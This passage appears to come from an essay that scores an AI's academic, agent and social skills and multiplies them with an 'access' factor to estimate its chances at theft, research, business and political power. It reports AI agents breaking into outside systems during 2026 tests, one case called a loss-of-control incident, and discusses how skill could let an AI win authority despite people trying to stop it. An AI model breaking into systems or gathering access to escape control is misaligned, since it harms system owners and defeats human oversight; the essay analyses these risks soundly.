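If skills can substitute for one another, the average score, (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.62, is a fair summary. If a plan needs all of them, multiplying the scores makes more sense. Suppose the plan has an academic, an agent and a social stage, and each score is the chance of passing that stage. The chance of passing all three is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.19. If any one skill is enough, the plan fails only when all three fail, so the chance of success is 1 − (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.985.

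| | Skills substitute (average) | All are needed (product) | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.985 |
| Social skill raised to 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.285 | 0.99 |
| Academic skill raised to 1 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1 |

When all the skills are needed, raising social skill from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the chance of success by half, while raising academic skill from 0.95 to 1 increases it by only about a twentieth. This is partly because academic skill has little room left to improve. But even when the two skills improve by the same small amount, the improvement in social skill raises the chance of success about 2.4 times as much (0.95/0.4).

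Exam scores are a poor guide to the danger. If the agent and social skills both rose to 0.9, the product would go from 0.19 to 0.77 with no change in academic skill.

Theft is often closest to the last column, because a thief can either break into accounts or con people without being good at both. AI agents from several companies broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, which suggests that harmful practical skill can arrive before good judgement. Envisioning's *Loss of control* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling one such case "a real loss of control incident". These incidents also weaken the claim that AI is easy to control. But keeping stolen money or computers for years takes planning and usually some help, because the owners want them back.

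How much a researcher needs practical skills depends on the subject. A mathematician can achieve a lot with academic skill alone. Multiplying the skills together describes medical research better, because a good idea is of little use until someone has run the experiments and persuaded patients to take part. But members of a research team can rely on each other's skills. If the AI's human partner has a social skill of 0.7 and handles all the dealings with people, the product rises from 0.19 to 0.33. The AI then depends on that person, who may quit or notice something wrong.

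Running a business mostly requires every skill at once. Claudius, the model that ran a shop for Anthropic, was good at finding suppliers, but that didn't help when it sold the goods for less than it had paid. A model with money could make up for some of its weaknesses by hiring people to do what it does badly, but it would still have to choose good employees and notice when they were cheating it.

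Politics is the hardest case for a machine with one great strength. A leader needs a workable plan, the ability to carry it out, and allies who stay when rivals try to win them over. If Patel is right, a leader also needs authority that other people recognise. One can add this to the example by multiplying the three skill scores by a fourth number, access, which is how much authority and control over resources people allow the AI. If access is 0.1, the product falls from 0.19 to 0.019, and even an AI with perfect scores in all three skills reaches only 0.1. This is the simplest form of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people can limit an AI's power by limiting its access, however clever it becomes.

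The calculation assumes that skill doesn't affect access, but a persuasive politician gets more authority and a good thief gets access that nobody meant to give. If raising the AI's social skill from 0.4 to 0.6 also raised its access from 0.1 to 0.2, the result would triple, from 0.019 to 0.057. Sceptics and defenders could agree on every test score in 2026 and still disagree about how strong this effect is, because none of those tests measured how much authority an AI can win and keep when people are trying to stop it.
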